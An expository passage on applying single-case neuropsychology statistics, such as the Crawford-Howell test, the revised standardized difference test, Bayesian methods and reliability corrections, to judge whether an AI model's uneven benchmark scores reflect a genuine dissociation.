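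The assumption that hidden scores are normally distributed can also be wrong. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 language models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks and compared their yes-or-no answers. They used tetrachoric correlation because two models can rank the questions identically by difficulty and still have a low ordinary correlation if one answers "yes" much more often.

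On two of the benchmarks, SciCode and OmniMath, the estimated correlations could not all be true at once. For example, if X and Z each have a correlation of 0.9 with Y, they can't have a correlation of −0.9 with each other. Moran and Whiting concluded that the assumption of normal hidden scores had failed, and treated their analysis of these benchmarks as exploratory. But sampling error can also make correlations inconsistent when a program estimates each one separately, so the inconsistency doesn't by itself prove that the assumption is wrong.

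Underestimating the correlation can lead a developer to release more bad models than it expects. In an example from Pollanen, a developer has 500 checkpoints, or saved versions of a model, ten of which meet its standard. It has 12 tests, each of which passes 30% of the bad checkpoints and fails 5% of the good ones, and it releases only checkpoints that pass all 12. The developer assumes that the correlation between the hidden scores is 0.2, in which case about 94% of the checkpoints it releases should be good. If the correlation is really 0.4, only about 62% should be good, and the expected number of bad releases rises from 0.4 to 4.3.

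### Models chosen because they excel at A

Evaluators often examine a model because it has done something impressive. Suppose a developer tests many models on A, picks one that scored +2.0, and then measures B. If r = 0.8, that model's expected score on B is +1.6. Statisticians call this drop regression to the mean. It happens because an extreme score on A usually reflects some strength or luck specific to A, which doesn't carry over to B.

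The formula used for the wedge also gives the variation around this expectation. Among ordinary models that score +2.0 on A, scores on B have a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), which is 0.6. About three in four of these models will therefore have a lower standardized score on B than on A. About 8% will have a statistically significant gap in favor of A, compared with 2.5% of all ordinary models.

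The remedy is to test how far the model falls short of its predicted score:

standardized shortfall = (r × score on A − score on B) ÷ √(1 − r²)

A model that scores +2.0 on A and +0.7 on B has a gap of 1.3, which gives a p-value of 0.04. But its B score is only 0.9 below the 1.6 predicted from its A score. That is 1.5 standard deviations, which gives a p-value of 0.13. The apparent dissociation comes from picking a model with a very high score on A.

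M's shortfall of 1.98 is equal to 3.3 standard deviations, with a p-value of about 0.001, so M still looks unusual on this test.

The shortfall test works no matter how the evaluator used the scores on A to choose M, because it compares M only with models that have the same score on A. It doesn't help if the evaluator chose M because its score on B was surprisingly low.

### Searching many pairs of tests

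Fifteen benchmarks form 105 pairs (15 × 14 ÷ 2). If 5% of the pairs show a significant gap by chance, an ordinary model will have about five apparent dissociations. An evaluator who checks all 105 pairs and reports only the largest gap could make almost any model look exceptional.

Differences between people's test scores are common for the same reason. The Wechsler Memory Scale reports several memory scores on a scale with a standard deviation of 15 points. *Apparently Abnormal Wechsler Memory Scale Index Score Patterns in the Normal Population* (Carrasco, Grups and colleagues, 2013) reports that 60% of the people in the sample used to set the test's norms had a difference of 15 points between some pair of these scores. It recommends that researchers state their hypotheses beforehand so that they make fewer comparisons.

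If the 105 gaps were independent, the probability of at least one significant result would be 99.5%. But they come from only 15 scores, and one unusually low score can create a large gap with each of the other 14. When every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation, the probability is about 82%, whatever that correlation is. This dependence makes false positives tend to occur together, but their average number is still about five.

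The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 105 pairs, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.00048, so M's p-value of 0.0016 is no longer significant. This correction keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5% however the comparisons depend on each other, but it can be too strict because it doesn't account for the overlap between pairs.

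If every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.8, the largest of the 105 gaps will be at least 2.0 for about 10% of ordinary models. Bonferroni's method, which is less exact, gives 16%. M's gap would therefore be strong evidence if the evaluator had planned to compare only A and B, but weak evidence if the evaluator found it by searching all 15 benchmarks.

Real benchmarks don't all have the same correlation with one another. Crawford, Garthwaite and Gault (2007), in *Estimating the Percentage of the Population with Abnormally Low Scores*, developed a simulation method for sets of neuropsychological tests that allows for this. Applied to AI models, it would work as follows:

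1. Enter the correlation between every pair of benchmarks.
2. Generate a large number of artificial models whose scores have those correlations and contain no real exceptions.
3. Count how many abnormally large gaps each artificial model has.
4. Find the share of artificial models with at least as many as M.

If M has seven significant gaps and 30% of the artificial models have seven or more, M's number of gaps is not unusual. The evaluator can compare M's largest gap with the largest gap in each artificial model. The evaluator can also use the same method to count abnormally low scores, or scores far from a model's own average.

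Correlation between scores makes it less common for healthy people to have any abnormal score, but more common to have several. The WAIS-III, an intelligence test, has four main scores. If these were independent, 18.5% of healthy people would have at least one abnormal score, defined as one in the lowest 5%, and 1.4% would have two or more. The simulation, which included the correlations, put these figures at 13.2% and 4.6%.

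Searching through models as well as tests multiplies the number of comparisons again. With 61 models and 24 tests, the fine-tuning study has 276 pairs of tests for each model, or 16,836 gaps. Even if no model were exceptional, about 840 of those gaps would be significant at the 5% level.

An evaluator who finds a large gap in this way can retest M with new questions for A and B. If the gap came from measurement error, it should shrink. If it persists, M's abilities in A and B are probably uneven, but the evaluator still has to account for the search before calling the gap exceptional, because many ordinary models may have real gaps too.

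## Testing one model against a small set of comparison models

The p-value of 0.0016 for M's gap was calculated as if the averages, standard deviations and correlation of the whole population of models were known. An evaluator with 20 comparison models can only estimate them, so that p-value is too low.

Neuropsychologists face a more severe version of this problem because they often compare one patient with fewer than ten healthy controls. From 1998 onwards, John Crawford, Paul Garthwaite and their colleagues developed tests for such small groups, which Rittmo and McIntosh have collected in a free software package. No published study of AI models appears to have used these tests. The arithmetic is the same for M, but whether other AI models can serve as controls is a separate question.

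### Why ordinary z-scores are overconfident

M's standardized score on B is −1.9. In a normal distribution, 2.9% of values are lower than that, so an evaluator might conclude that about 3% of models would do worse than M. Neuropsychologists used to reason about patients the same way, using z-scores.

This gives too much confidence for two reasons. The average of 20 models differs from the population average, so M's distance from it is partly error. The standard deviation is also an estimate, and in small samples it is more often too low than too high. With five comparison models, it is too low about 59% of the time. One time in twenty, it is less than 42% of the true value, so a model that is one true standard deviation below average appears to be at least 2.4 below.

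Underestimating the comparison models' standard deviation adds more false alarms than overestimating it prevents, because few ordinary models score low enough to raise a false alarm. If an evaluator calls every model with a z-score below −1.645 abnormally low, this should flag 5% of ordinary models. The actual rate is 6.2% with 20 comparison models, 7.6% with ten and 10.4% with five.

### Testing a single low score

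The remedy for a single measure came from biology, and Crawford and the psychologist David Howell brought it into neuropsychology in 1998:

t = (model's score − average of the comparison models) ÷ (s × √((n + 1) ÷ n))

Here n is the number of comparison models and s is the standard deviation of their scores. The square root term accounts for the error in the average. An ordinary model's score has a variance of s², and the average of n models has a variance of s² ÷ n, so the difference between them has a variance of s² × (n + 1) ÷ n.

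The evaluator then looks up t in the t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, the amount of independent information available for estimating the spread. The t-distribution has fatter tails than the normal distribution, which allows for the error in s. With hundreds of comparison models, the two distributions are almost the same.

For M's score on B, t is (20 − 58) ÷ (20 × 1.025), or −1.85. With 19 degrees of freedom, the one-sided p-value is 0.04, compared with 0.029 for the z-score. On A, t is 0.10, which is well within the normal range.

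The one-sided p-value also estimates the share of ordinary models that would score lower than M. The estimate is about 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4% to 13%. Twenty comparison models are therefore enough to show that M's score on B is low, but not to tell whether 1 in 12 ordinary models would score lower or only 1 in 200.

The more familiar one-sample t-test is wrong here because it only tests whether M's score equals the population average, which is true of hardly any model. It would divide M's distance from the average by s ÷ √n and give a t of −8.5. With 20 comparison models, about 65% of ordinary models would come out as significantly different.

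According to the statistics pages of MRC CBU, a brain-research unit in Cambridge, the disagreement is about whether the single case's score should have a variance. The one-sample test treats the score as a fixed number. Crawford and Howell's test gives it the same variance as the controls' scores, which is right if the null hypothesis is that M is an ordinary model. In *Single case research in neuropsychology*, Crawford and Garthwaite compared five tests based on the t-distribution. Three of them were the same test under different names, and that test produced more false positives than the z-score it was supposed to improve on.

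### Testing the gap

If A and B share a scale, an evaluator can test the raw difference between them. The unstandardized difference test is the previous formula applied to differences:

t = [(A score − average on A) − (B score − average on B)] ÷ √[(sA² + sB² − 2 × r × sA × sB) × (n + 1) ÷ n]

Here sA and sB are the standard deviations of the comparison models' scores on tests A and B, and r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. This version would suit a set of questions asked in both English and French, provided the scores had a similar spread in each language.

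The unstandardized test doesn't suit A and B, because their standard deviations differ. A model that is two standard deviations below average on both tests, scoring 60% on A and 18% on B, has a standardized gap of zero. The unstandardized test gives it a t of 1.45 in favor of A, because the same relative weakness lowers its score by twice as many points on B as on A.

Standardizing the scores first solves this. In 1957, Payne and Jones proposed dividing the gap by the standard deviation it would have if r were exactly right:

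z = gap ÷ √(2 − 2r)

This is the known-correlation calculation that gave M a z of 3.16. With a small sample, however, the evaluator has estimated two averages, two standard deviations and a correlation, and the formula does not account for the error in these five estimates.

In 2005, Crawford and Garthwaite used simulations to measure how often tests wrongly classify an individual's gap as abnormal. For each condition, they drew a million samples of controls, each with an extra individual from the same population. With five controls and a nominal error rate of 5%, the Payne-Jones formula was wrong 21 to 26% of the time.

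Their replacement, the revised standardized difference test (RSDT), was wrong 5.2 to 5.6% of the time. It was hard to construct because the standardized scores now contain estimated standard deviations, and the difference between two such scores doesn't follow a t-distribution. Garthwaite and Crawford found a divisor that makes it follow one approximately. The divisor contains the critical value of t, so the evaluator has to find the value of t at which the gap would be exactly on the borderline of significance. That means solving a quadratic equation:

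a = (1 + r) × (1 − r²)

b = (1 − r) × [4(n − 1)² + 4(1 + r)(n − 1) + (1 + r)(5 + r)]

d = −2 × gap² × n(n − 1)² ÷ (n + 1)

t = √[(−b + √(b² − 4ad)) ÷ 2a]

The values a, b and d are intermediate. The evaluator looks up t with n − 1 degrees of freedom and adds the sign by hand, since the formula always gives a positive number.

For M, with a gap of 2.0, r = 0.8 and n = 20, a is 0.648, b is 318.2 and d is −2,750.5. This gives a t of 2.91 and a two-sided p-value of 0.009. M's gap is still significant, but the p-value is more than five times what it was when the population's figures were taken as known, because the formula in effect raises the standard deviation of the gap from 0.63 to 0.69 and the t-distribution has fatter tails.

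The table shows the RSDT result for the same scores with four values of r among the 20 comparison models.

| Correlation (r) | RSDT t | p-value from the RSDT | p-value if r and the other figures were exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.87 | 0.077 | 0.046 |
| 0.7 | 2.39 | 0.027 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 2.91 | 0.009 | 0.0016 |
| 0.9 | 4.07 | 0.0007 | 0.000008 |

At r = 0.5, M's gap is no longer significant. That value is only just outside the range of true correlations compatible with an observed correlation of 0.8 in 20 models, which is about 0.55 to 0.92. The RSDT keeps its false-alarm rate close to 5% despite this uncertainty, but a different set of 20 comparison models could have produced a quite different p-value for a particular model. Reports of a gap should therefore include r and n.

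The RSDT doesn't correct for having picked M because of its high score on A. An evaluator who picked M for that reason can use the shortfall test from the last section. Adjusted for the small sample, M's shortfall gives a t of 3.13 on 18 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.006.

### The three criteria for a classical dissociation

Under the formal criteria of Crawford and colleagues, with the tests as revised in 2005, M shows a classical dissociation if:

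- its score on B is significantly below those of the comparison models on Crawford and Howell's test (one-sided);
- its score on A is not;
- the gap between the two is significant on the RSDT (two-sided).

M meets all three, with p-values of 0.04 on B and 0.009 for the gap, and a normal score on A.

The gap test rules out models whose two scores fall just either side of the cut-off for a low score. Without it, generally weak models would often count as dissociations. For example, if a model's two standardized scores differ but average exactly to the cut-off, one must be below it and the other above, so the model would meet the first two criteria. The gaps between such models' scores are no larger on average than those of other models, so only about 5% of them would pass an accurate test of the gap.

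In Crawford and Garthwaite's simulations, the two-part rule very often falsely indicated a dissociation in patients with equally severe deficits on two tasks. Adding the gap test reduced these errors to an acceptable level. Among simulated healthy people, the full criteria misclassified at most 2.51%.

The two rules can disagree, as they do for DF, a patient whose brain damage affects her ability to recognize objects by sight. She took part in a study of the size-weight illusion, in which the smaller of two equally heavy objects feels heavier. Researchers expected her illusion to be abnormally weak when she could only see the objects and normal when she could feel their size. Rittmo and McIntosh compared her scores with those of 28 controls. Her illusion was significantly weaker than the controls' by sight (p = 0.048) and within the normal range by touch, so she meets the first two criteria.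 But the RSDT gives a p-value of 0.32 for the gap between the two conditions, which means that about one healthy person in three would have a gap at least that large in either direction.

Research on developmental prosopagnosia, a lifelong difficulty in recognizing faces, follows the same rule. In *On the Relation between Face and Object Recognition in Developmental Prosopagnosia*, two participants scored normally on all the tests with houses, cars and other objects. The researchers still required an abnormal gap between face and object recognition to call it a dissociation, and they found none.

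*Simple dissociations for a higher-powered neuropsychology* argues that the criteria demand too much and that only the significant gap is logically necessary. If M had scored 24% on B instead of 20%, it would have failed the first criterion (p = 0.057), but its gap would still have been significant (p = 0.017). It seems odd to deny that such a model has an unusual profile. But a model that is average on B and outstanding on A can also have a significant gap, and it would be misleading to say that model lacks B. The gap test alone therefore supports a claim about M's profile, but the claim that M is weak at B also needs the first criterion.

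For a double dissociation, suppose another model, N, scores 60% on A (2.0 standard deviations below average) and 62% on B (0.2 above average). N meets the criteria in reverse. The evaluator may also want to know whether M really beats N on A and N really beats M on B, which is the crossover that Shallice requires. A second group of programs, published as *Bayesian Single-Case Methods*, compares two cases using the spread of the control sample. The simplest such test for one measure divides the difference between the two scores by s × √2. M and N are 2.1 standard deviations apart on each test, which gives a t of 1.48 and a p-value of 0.15. So two models can each have a significant gap between A and B even though neither test reliably distinguishes one model from the other.

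Evaluators who test every model in a set need to leave each model out of its own comparison group and adjust the significance threshold for the number of tests. *Frontotemporal lobar degeneration and social behaviour* applied the RSDT to 19 patients with a Bonferroni correction, which lowered the threshold to 0.0026. If M had been picked out as the most uneven of 21 tested models, the threshold would be 0.0024, and M's p-value of 0.009 would not be significant.

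### The Bayesian version

The RSDT gives no confidence interval, and its p-value is only an approximate estimate of how many ordinary models have a larger gap. Crawford and Garthwaite (2007), in *Comparison of a single case to a control or normative sample*, solved both problems with a Bayesian test. It starts from the many populations that could have produced the comparison models' scores, instead of a single best estimate. Applied to M, a computer would do the following:

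1. Draw a plausible pair of true standard deviations and a true correlation, given the scores of the 20 comparison models.
2. Draw plausible true averages to go with them.
3. Standardize M's scores with these numbers and work out what share of that population would have a larger gap.
4. Repeat this thousands of times.

The average of the results is the estimated share of ordinary models with a larger gap, and the middle 95% of the results form a credible interval. For DF, this method estimates that 16% of healthy people would have a larger gap in the same direction, with an interval from 4.5% to 34%. The two-sided p-value is 0.32, the same as from the RSDT.

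For single scores and unstandardized differences, the Bayesian and conventional methods give the same answers. They differ for standardized differences because the Bayesian test accounts for error in the standard deviations used to standardize the two scores. The software described in *Bayesian Single-Case Methods* has a "belt and braces" option that reports a dissociation only if the difference is significant on both the Bayesian test and the RSDT. It also labels the result "putatively classical", presumably because a score within the normal range doesn't prove that a patient's ability is undamaged.

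The user has to choose a prior, a rule for how plausible each population is before seeing any data. Rittmo and McIntosh recommend one that discards some of the draws and is more likely to discard those with a correlation close to 1 or −1. It also treats the sample as one control smaller than it is, because the credible intervals were too narrow without that adjustment.

### Comparing M with models of similar strength

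M may differ from the comparison models in ways that affect its scores. For example, if M was trained with much less computing power, a low score on B is unsurprising. A later extension of the Bayesian test adjusts for such differences by including covariates, which are other variables that help predict the scores. It fits a regression of each measure on the covariates among the comparison models, then compares M's scores with those expected of a model with the same covariate values. In neuropsychology, the covariate is often age or years of education. *Disentangling interoception*, which tested how well stroke patients sensed their own heartbeat, used the patients' heart rate as a covariate.

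Training compute, usually on a logarithmic scale, and general capability would be natural covariates for AI models. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analyzed the scores of 156 language models on ten benchmarks and found a general factor behind them. An evaluator could score each model's general capability by averaging its standardized results on several benchmarks. The average would have to exclude A and B, because otherwise the adjustment would remove part of the gap being tested.

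In an invented example, compute correlates at 0.8 with both A and B. The table shows what happens to M's scores if its compute is average or 1.5 standard deviations below average. It treats the population's figures as exact to keep the arithmetic simple.

| M's compute | Score expected on both tests | M on A, given its compute | M on B, given its compute | Gap ÷ its standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
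| Average | 0 | +0.17 | −3.17 | 3.16 |
| 1.5 below average | −1.2 | +2.17 | −1.17 | 3.16 |

The last column is the same in both rows as it is without any covariate, because compute affects A and B equally in this example and cancels when we subtract one from the other. But the gap means something different in each row. In the first, M is a typical model that is unusually weak at B, while in the second it is a small model that does about as well on B as expected and surprisingly well on A.

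A covariate changes the gap itself only if it is more closely related to one measure than to the other. Suppose B consists of questions about obscure facts, and compute correlates at 0.9 with B but only 0.5 with A. Ordinary models with as little compute as M has in the second row would then average a gap of 0.6 in favor of A, which would account for almost a third of M's gap.

Each covariate uses up one degree of freedom. Rittmo and McIntosh cite a rule of thumb that a covariate should have a correlation of more than 0.3 with the measures. As a demonstration, they add age to the analysis of DF, although its correlation with the visual illusion is weaker than that. Her p-value for the visual test goes from 0.048 to 0.052. This trivial change crosses the conventional 0.05 threshold, so an evaluator who tries several covariates and keeps the one that gives the preferred answer can easily change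 the verdict.

The comparison models should include some with more of the covariate than M and some with less. Otherwise, predicting M's result requires extending the regression line beyond the data. When the covariate is training compute, this is a serious restriction for the developer of the largest model yet trained, because no comparison model used as much. Commercial developers also often keep their models' compute secret, in which case general capability may be the only usable covariate.

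### How often the tests miss a real exception

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real exception. When the test concerns a single model, adding comparison models can increase its power only up to a limit.

Suppose a developer takes an ordinary model and removes enough of its skill at B to lower its score by two standard deviations. If the original model was above average at B, the altered model may still score within the normal range. With 15 comparison models, Crawford and Howell's test would detect the deficit about 58% of the time. Knowing the population's average and standard deviation exactly would raise this to only 64%, because the evaluator still wouldn't know the model's original score.

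Lowering B in this way also adds 2.0 to the model's gap. With perfect knowledge of the population, the gap test would detect this gap 89% of the time if the correlation between A and B is 0.8, but only 52% of the time if it is 0.5. A classical dissociation also requires a significantly low score on B, so the model would meet the full criteria at most 64% of the time in either case. In a simulation by Rittmo and McIntosh with 15 controls, a correlation of 0.5 and an expected gap of 2.5, the RSDT detected the gap 61% of the time.

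A non-significant gap is therefore poor evidence that a model's capabilities are even. Rittmo and McIntosh argue that for some purposes these missed exceptions may do more harm than extra false alarms would. Developers have an advantage over neurologists, who seldom have test results from before a patient's injury. A developer who removes a skill can test the same model before and after the removal.

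### Very high scores and skewed scores

The RSDT becomes unreliable when both of a model's scores are far from average in the same direction. According to Rittmo and McIntosh, the false-alarm rate begins to climb once both scores are more than two standard deviations from average, and it reaches nearly 35% at eight.

The formula uses only the gap between M's two scores, so +0.1 and −1.9 give the same result as +8 and +6. But an error in the estimated standard deviations distorts a score in proportion to its distance from the average. If the evaluator's estimate of the standard deviation on A is 10% too small, a model that is really at +8 on both tests will appear to be at +8.9 on A, creating a false gap of 0.9. With 20 comparison models and a correlation of 0.8, such errors typically shift the gap by about 1.1 in either direction at that distance, while the gap of an ordinary model has a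 standard deviation of just 0.63.

A gap of eight standard deviations would be extraordinary for a patient, but a new frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) can easily differ that much from its comparison models. If the comparison models average 4% on a hard test with a standard deviation of 3 points, a new model that solves 40% of the tasks is 12 standard deviations above them. The Bayesian test works better here because it allows for the error in each standard deviation. But it can't make up for information missing from the comparison models' scores, so an evaluator would do better to find stronger comparison models.

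The tests also assume normally distributed scores, which can be badly wrong when many models score almost perfectly. If most models lose a few points and a small number lose many, so that the points lost follow an exponential distribution, about 5% of models will score at least two standard deviations below average, compared with 2.3% in a normal distribution. At three standard deviations the figures are 1.8% and 0.13%, so an evaluator relying on the normal curve would think such a low score is about 14 times as rare as it is. Crawford and Garthwaite found in 2005 that their full criteria held up well with skewed control data, which is some reassurance about dissociations but doesn't make the p-value for a single low score accurate.

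### What AI researchers have used instead

The published work closest to a single-case test of AI models uses neuropsychologists' test materials and one of their cut-offs. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) gave 51 vision tests to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three models from 2024 that could answer questions about images. It counted any score more than two standard deviations below the average of healthy adults as a deficit. On the 50 tests with a usable standard deviation, two of the models had 18 deficits each and the third had 16, while an ordinary person would have about one. The models did well at naming objects and badly at tasks such as comparing the lengths of lines.

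Chance can't explain that many deficits, and the researchers also found a significant difference between the kinds of test when they averaged the three models. But working out how unusual one model's gap is would require the correlation between naming objects and judging lines among healthy people, which that comparison doesn't use. How unusual a model looks also depends heavily on the choice of people as the comparison group. Each model's profile is strange for a person, but the three profiles were very similar, with correlations above 0.79 between the models' scores across the 51 tests. As far as three models can show, each profile is typical for a model of its kind.

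Other researchers compare a model with an altered version of itself. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes deliberately damaging language models so that their answers resemble the speech of people with aphasia, then testing whether the damage had spread to other tasks. One of those tests had 15 short questions, and the researchers counted it as affected if the damaged model lost two or more of them. That is a sensible rule of thumb for such a short test, but its false-alarm rate is unknown.

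Crawford and Garthwaite's methods could supply one. The evaluator would make 20 more copies of the model, damage each to the same extent in random places, and use them as the comparison models. A loss of two questions would mean little if most of the randomly damaged copies lost two as well.

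## How noise, difficulty and scoring create false dissociations

M's gap of 2.0 is unusual among models that took the same tests (p = 0.009). But the gap is calculated from two test scores, which depend on luck, the difficulty of the questions and the rule for turning answers into marks, as well as on M's capabilities. Any of these other factors can produce a gap when a model's capabilities are even, or hide a real difference between them.

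### Why a gap contains more error than either score

A model's score would change somewhat if the evaluator asked different questions about the same subject, reworded the instructions or ran the model again. Suppose the scores on A and B each have a reliability of 0.9, meaning that variations like these account for 10% of the variance in each set.

The gap between the two scores is much less reliable. Subtraction cancels most of what the scores have in common, which is mainly real ability, but it doesn't cancel independent errors. At r = 0.8, the variance of the gap is 0.4. Each standardized score contributes an error variance of 0.1, so error makes up 0.2 of that 0.4, and the reliability of the gap is 0.5. For two measures with equal variances, the general formula is:

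reliability of the gap = (average reliability of A and B − r) ÷ (1 − r)

| Correlation (r) | A and B both have reliability 0.95 | Both 0.9 | Both 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0 | impossible |

The last entry is impossible because two measures with independent errors can't correlate more strongly than the geometric mean of their reliabilities. Mohiyeddini (2026) makes this point in *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research*, in reply to the common view that differences between scores are always unreliable. These differences can be quite reliable if the two measures are precise and moderately correlated.

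Difference scores can be much less reliable than the scores they are calculated from. In the Stroop task, people name a word's ink color, and they are slower if the word spells a different color. *The Relationship between Stroop and Stop-Signal Measures of Inhibition in Adolescents* reports reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.93 for the average response times in each condition, but only 0.02 to 0.25 for scores based on differences between conditions. Those scores were less reliable because people who were fast in one condition were fast in the others too.

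If M is an ordinary model and its gap has a reliability of 0.5, the best estimate of its real gap is 1.0, half the gap the evaluator observed. A retest with new questions would, on average, also give a gap of 1.0.

The p-value already allows for this error, since the comparison models' scores contain it too, but only if the evaluator measures M as precisely as the others. Suppose M answers only a quarter of the questions in B, perhaps because it is expensive to run. The error variance of its standardized score on B rises from 0.1 to 0.4, and the chance of wrongly finding a significant gap in an ordinary model rises from 5% to about 14%.

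Reliability also depends on which models take the test. In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) explain that reliability falls when the people tested differ less, even if the error stays the same. Suppose the error in a test has a standard deviation of 3 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 9 points, the reliability is 0.9. If the models are closely matched and their true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, it is 0.5. An evaluator therefore can't apply a reliability figure from a study of widely varying models to a handful of similar ones.

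A gap between two scores can be unreliable even when both tests are good. *Beyond classical metrics*, a paper on physiological measurements, notes that the reliability of a difference will be close to zero if the true difference hardly varies between people. Likewise, if every model is about as good at A as at B, any gaps between their scores are mostly error.

### Correcting a correlation for noise

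Independent errors also make the correlation between two measures lower than the correlation between the underlying abilities. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman published a formula to correct for this:

latent correlation = r ÷ √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

If r is 0.8 and both reliabilities are 0.8, the latent correlation is 0.8 ÷ 0.8, or 1. A and B then measure a single ability, and every gap among the comparison models is measurement error. If both reliabilities are 0.9, the latent correlation is 0.89, and about half the variance in the gaps reflects real differences between two abilities. These two cases look identical when each model has one score per test, so an evaluator needs the reliabilities to tell them apart.

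Noise can make a strong correlation look weak. In *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023) simulated 200 people taking two tests of the ability to suppress an automatic response. With a realistic amount of noise, a true correlation of 0.78 appeared as 0.33. A researcher who took the lower figure at face value might conclude that the tests measure largely separate abilities.

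In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analyzed the answers of more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and concluded that the usual way of reporting scores understates how closely AI benchmarks are related.

Spearman's correction is often too imprecise to settle whether A and B measure one ability or two. Even if the evaluator knew that both reliabilities were exactly 0.8, having only 20 comparison models would leave a range of 0.69 to 1.15 for the latent correlation. The evaluator usually has to estimate the reliabilities as well. If 20 models take a test twice and the average of their two scores has a true reliability of 0.9, the estimate can easily fall anywhere from 0.75 to 0.96. *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error* (2019) notes that the usual confidence intervals treat the reliabilities as known, and it offers a method that allows for uncertainty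 in the correlation and both reliabilities.

Rouder and colleagues also simulated the correction, with a true correlation of 0.80. The corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and about 10% were above 1, the maximum possible correlation.

Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, found a more extreme example in machine learning. In each of 100 classes of about 500 images, they correlated two measures of how hard an image is for a model to learn. They averaged the scores over two training runs, and some of the estimated reliabilities were close to zero or negative. Spearman's formula gave a correlation beyond ±1 in 70 of the classes, and the largest was about 24,000. Because the formula divides by an estimate that can fall arbitrarily close to zero, its expected squared error is infinite. Li and Ni prove that this is true even if researchers estimate the correlation and the reliabilities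 from separate training runs.

Their alternative is to correct only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then to divide by the upper ends of their confidence intervals. This makes the correction smaller and prevents it from growing without limit. In simulations with 500 items, it more than halved the average squared error compared with no correction, but it helps only when the evaluator can estimate the reliabilities well.

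The formula also assumes that errors in A and B are independent. If the evaluator measures both in a single run with the same instructions, unlucky wording may lower both scores. Li and Ni found a correlation of 0.28 between the errors in their two measures when both came from the same training run. Shared errors raise the observed correlation, so applying the formula to it can make two abilities look like one. They also partly cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, which makes the gap more reliable. If the errors in A and B had a correlation of 0.5, the reliability of the gap in the earlier example would be 0.75 instead of 0.5. To avoid inflating the correlation, Li and Ni calculate it using scores for the two measures from different runs.

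An evaluator shouldn't use the corrected correlation to calculate M's p-value. In *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, Schumacker repeats the psychologist Paul Muchinsky's warning that corrected correlations are unsuitable for significance tests and no substitute for precise measurement. M's scores still contain error, so its gap should be compared with gaps that also contain error. Using the corrected 0.89 instead of the observed 0.8 would make M's gap look like 4.2 standard deviations instead of 3.2. With a latent correlation of 1, the formula would treat any gap as infinitely significant.

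### The test that best separates strong from weak

In the 1970s, Loren and Jean Chapman were studying disordered thought in people with schizophrenia. Patients tended to do worse than healthy people on almost every task, so researchers looked for tasks on which they did especially badly. Chapman and Chapman (1984), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recall that the findings kept contradicting each other. During a seminar with graduate students, they began to suspect that many of the supposedly specific deficits, including some they had found themselves, came from the patients' general weakness across tasks.

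They attributed this to differences in discriminating power, which is how well a test separates strong performers from weak ones. A generally weak group will fall furthest behind on the test with the most discriminating power, even if the same ability determines performance on every test. Other things being equal, the tests with the most discriminating power tend to have questions of medium difficulty.

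The Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing, makes the reason easy to see. It gives the probability of a correct answer in terms of log odds, which is the natural logarithm of the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong:

log odds of a correct answer = model's ability − question's difficulty

Consider two models whose abilities are +1 and −1, and three tests of that single ability.

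| Test | Difficulty of its questions | Stronger model | Weaker model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −3 | 98% | 88% | 10 points |
| Medium | 0 | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| Hard | +3 | 12% | 2% | 10 points |

The tests measure only one ability, and the weaker model has less of it. But if A is the easy test and B the medium one, the weaker model seems to have kept most of capability A and lost most of capability B. If A is the medium test and B the hard one, it seems to have lost most of A and kept most of B.

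Standardized scores remove part of this artefact, because ordinary models also differ by more points on the medium test, but they don't remove the part caused by unequal reliability. Suppose A and B measure the same ability, with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.95. A model three standard deviations below average in that ability will score on average −2.1 on A and −2.9 on B, because error accounts for more of the spread on A. About 16% of such models will have a significant gap in favor of A, compared with 2.5% of all ordinary models. Most of those gaps will look like classical dissociations, because a gap that large usually requires a lucky score on A that brings the model into the normal range.

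M's scores have this pattern, so the evaluator needs to know how reliable A is. If A is imprecise, a score of +0.1 is weak evidence that M is really about average.

Chapman and Chapman later proposed measuring a test's discriminating power by its true score variance, which is its reliability multiplied by the variance of its scores. If A and B both have reliabilities of 0.9, and their standard deviations are 10 and 20, their true score variances are 0.9 × 10² = 90 and 0.9 × 20² = 360. A general weakness would therefore lower a model's score by about twice as many percentage points on B as on A.

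A deficit is more convincing when it appears on the less discriminating test. *Proactive and reactive cognitive control and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex dysfunction* uses this argument about people with schizophrenia who did badly on one attention task and relatively well on the Stroop task. True score variance was 2.74 for the key trials in the attention task and 15.76 for those in the Stroop task. A general weakness alone should have produced the larger deficit on the Stroop task. M's evaluator can't make the same argument from the raw scores, because M's deficit is on B.

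True score variance is at best a rough guide to how well a test detects real differences in ability. *Limitations of true score variance to measure discriminating power* (2010) describes simulations in which two groups with different abilities took many kinds of test. True score variance explained only about 10% of the variation in how well the tests detected real differences. Detection depended on a complicated mix of difficulty, reliability, number of questions and other features.

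### Matching the two tests

Chapman and Chapman recommended in 1973 that researchers address this problem by matching the two tests before using them on patients. The tests should have the same reliability and a similar distribution of scores, and their questions should have the same average difficulty and a similar spread of difficulties. Researchers should check the match in healthy people only.

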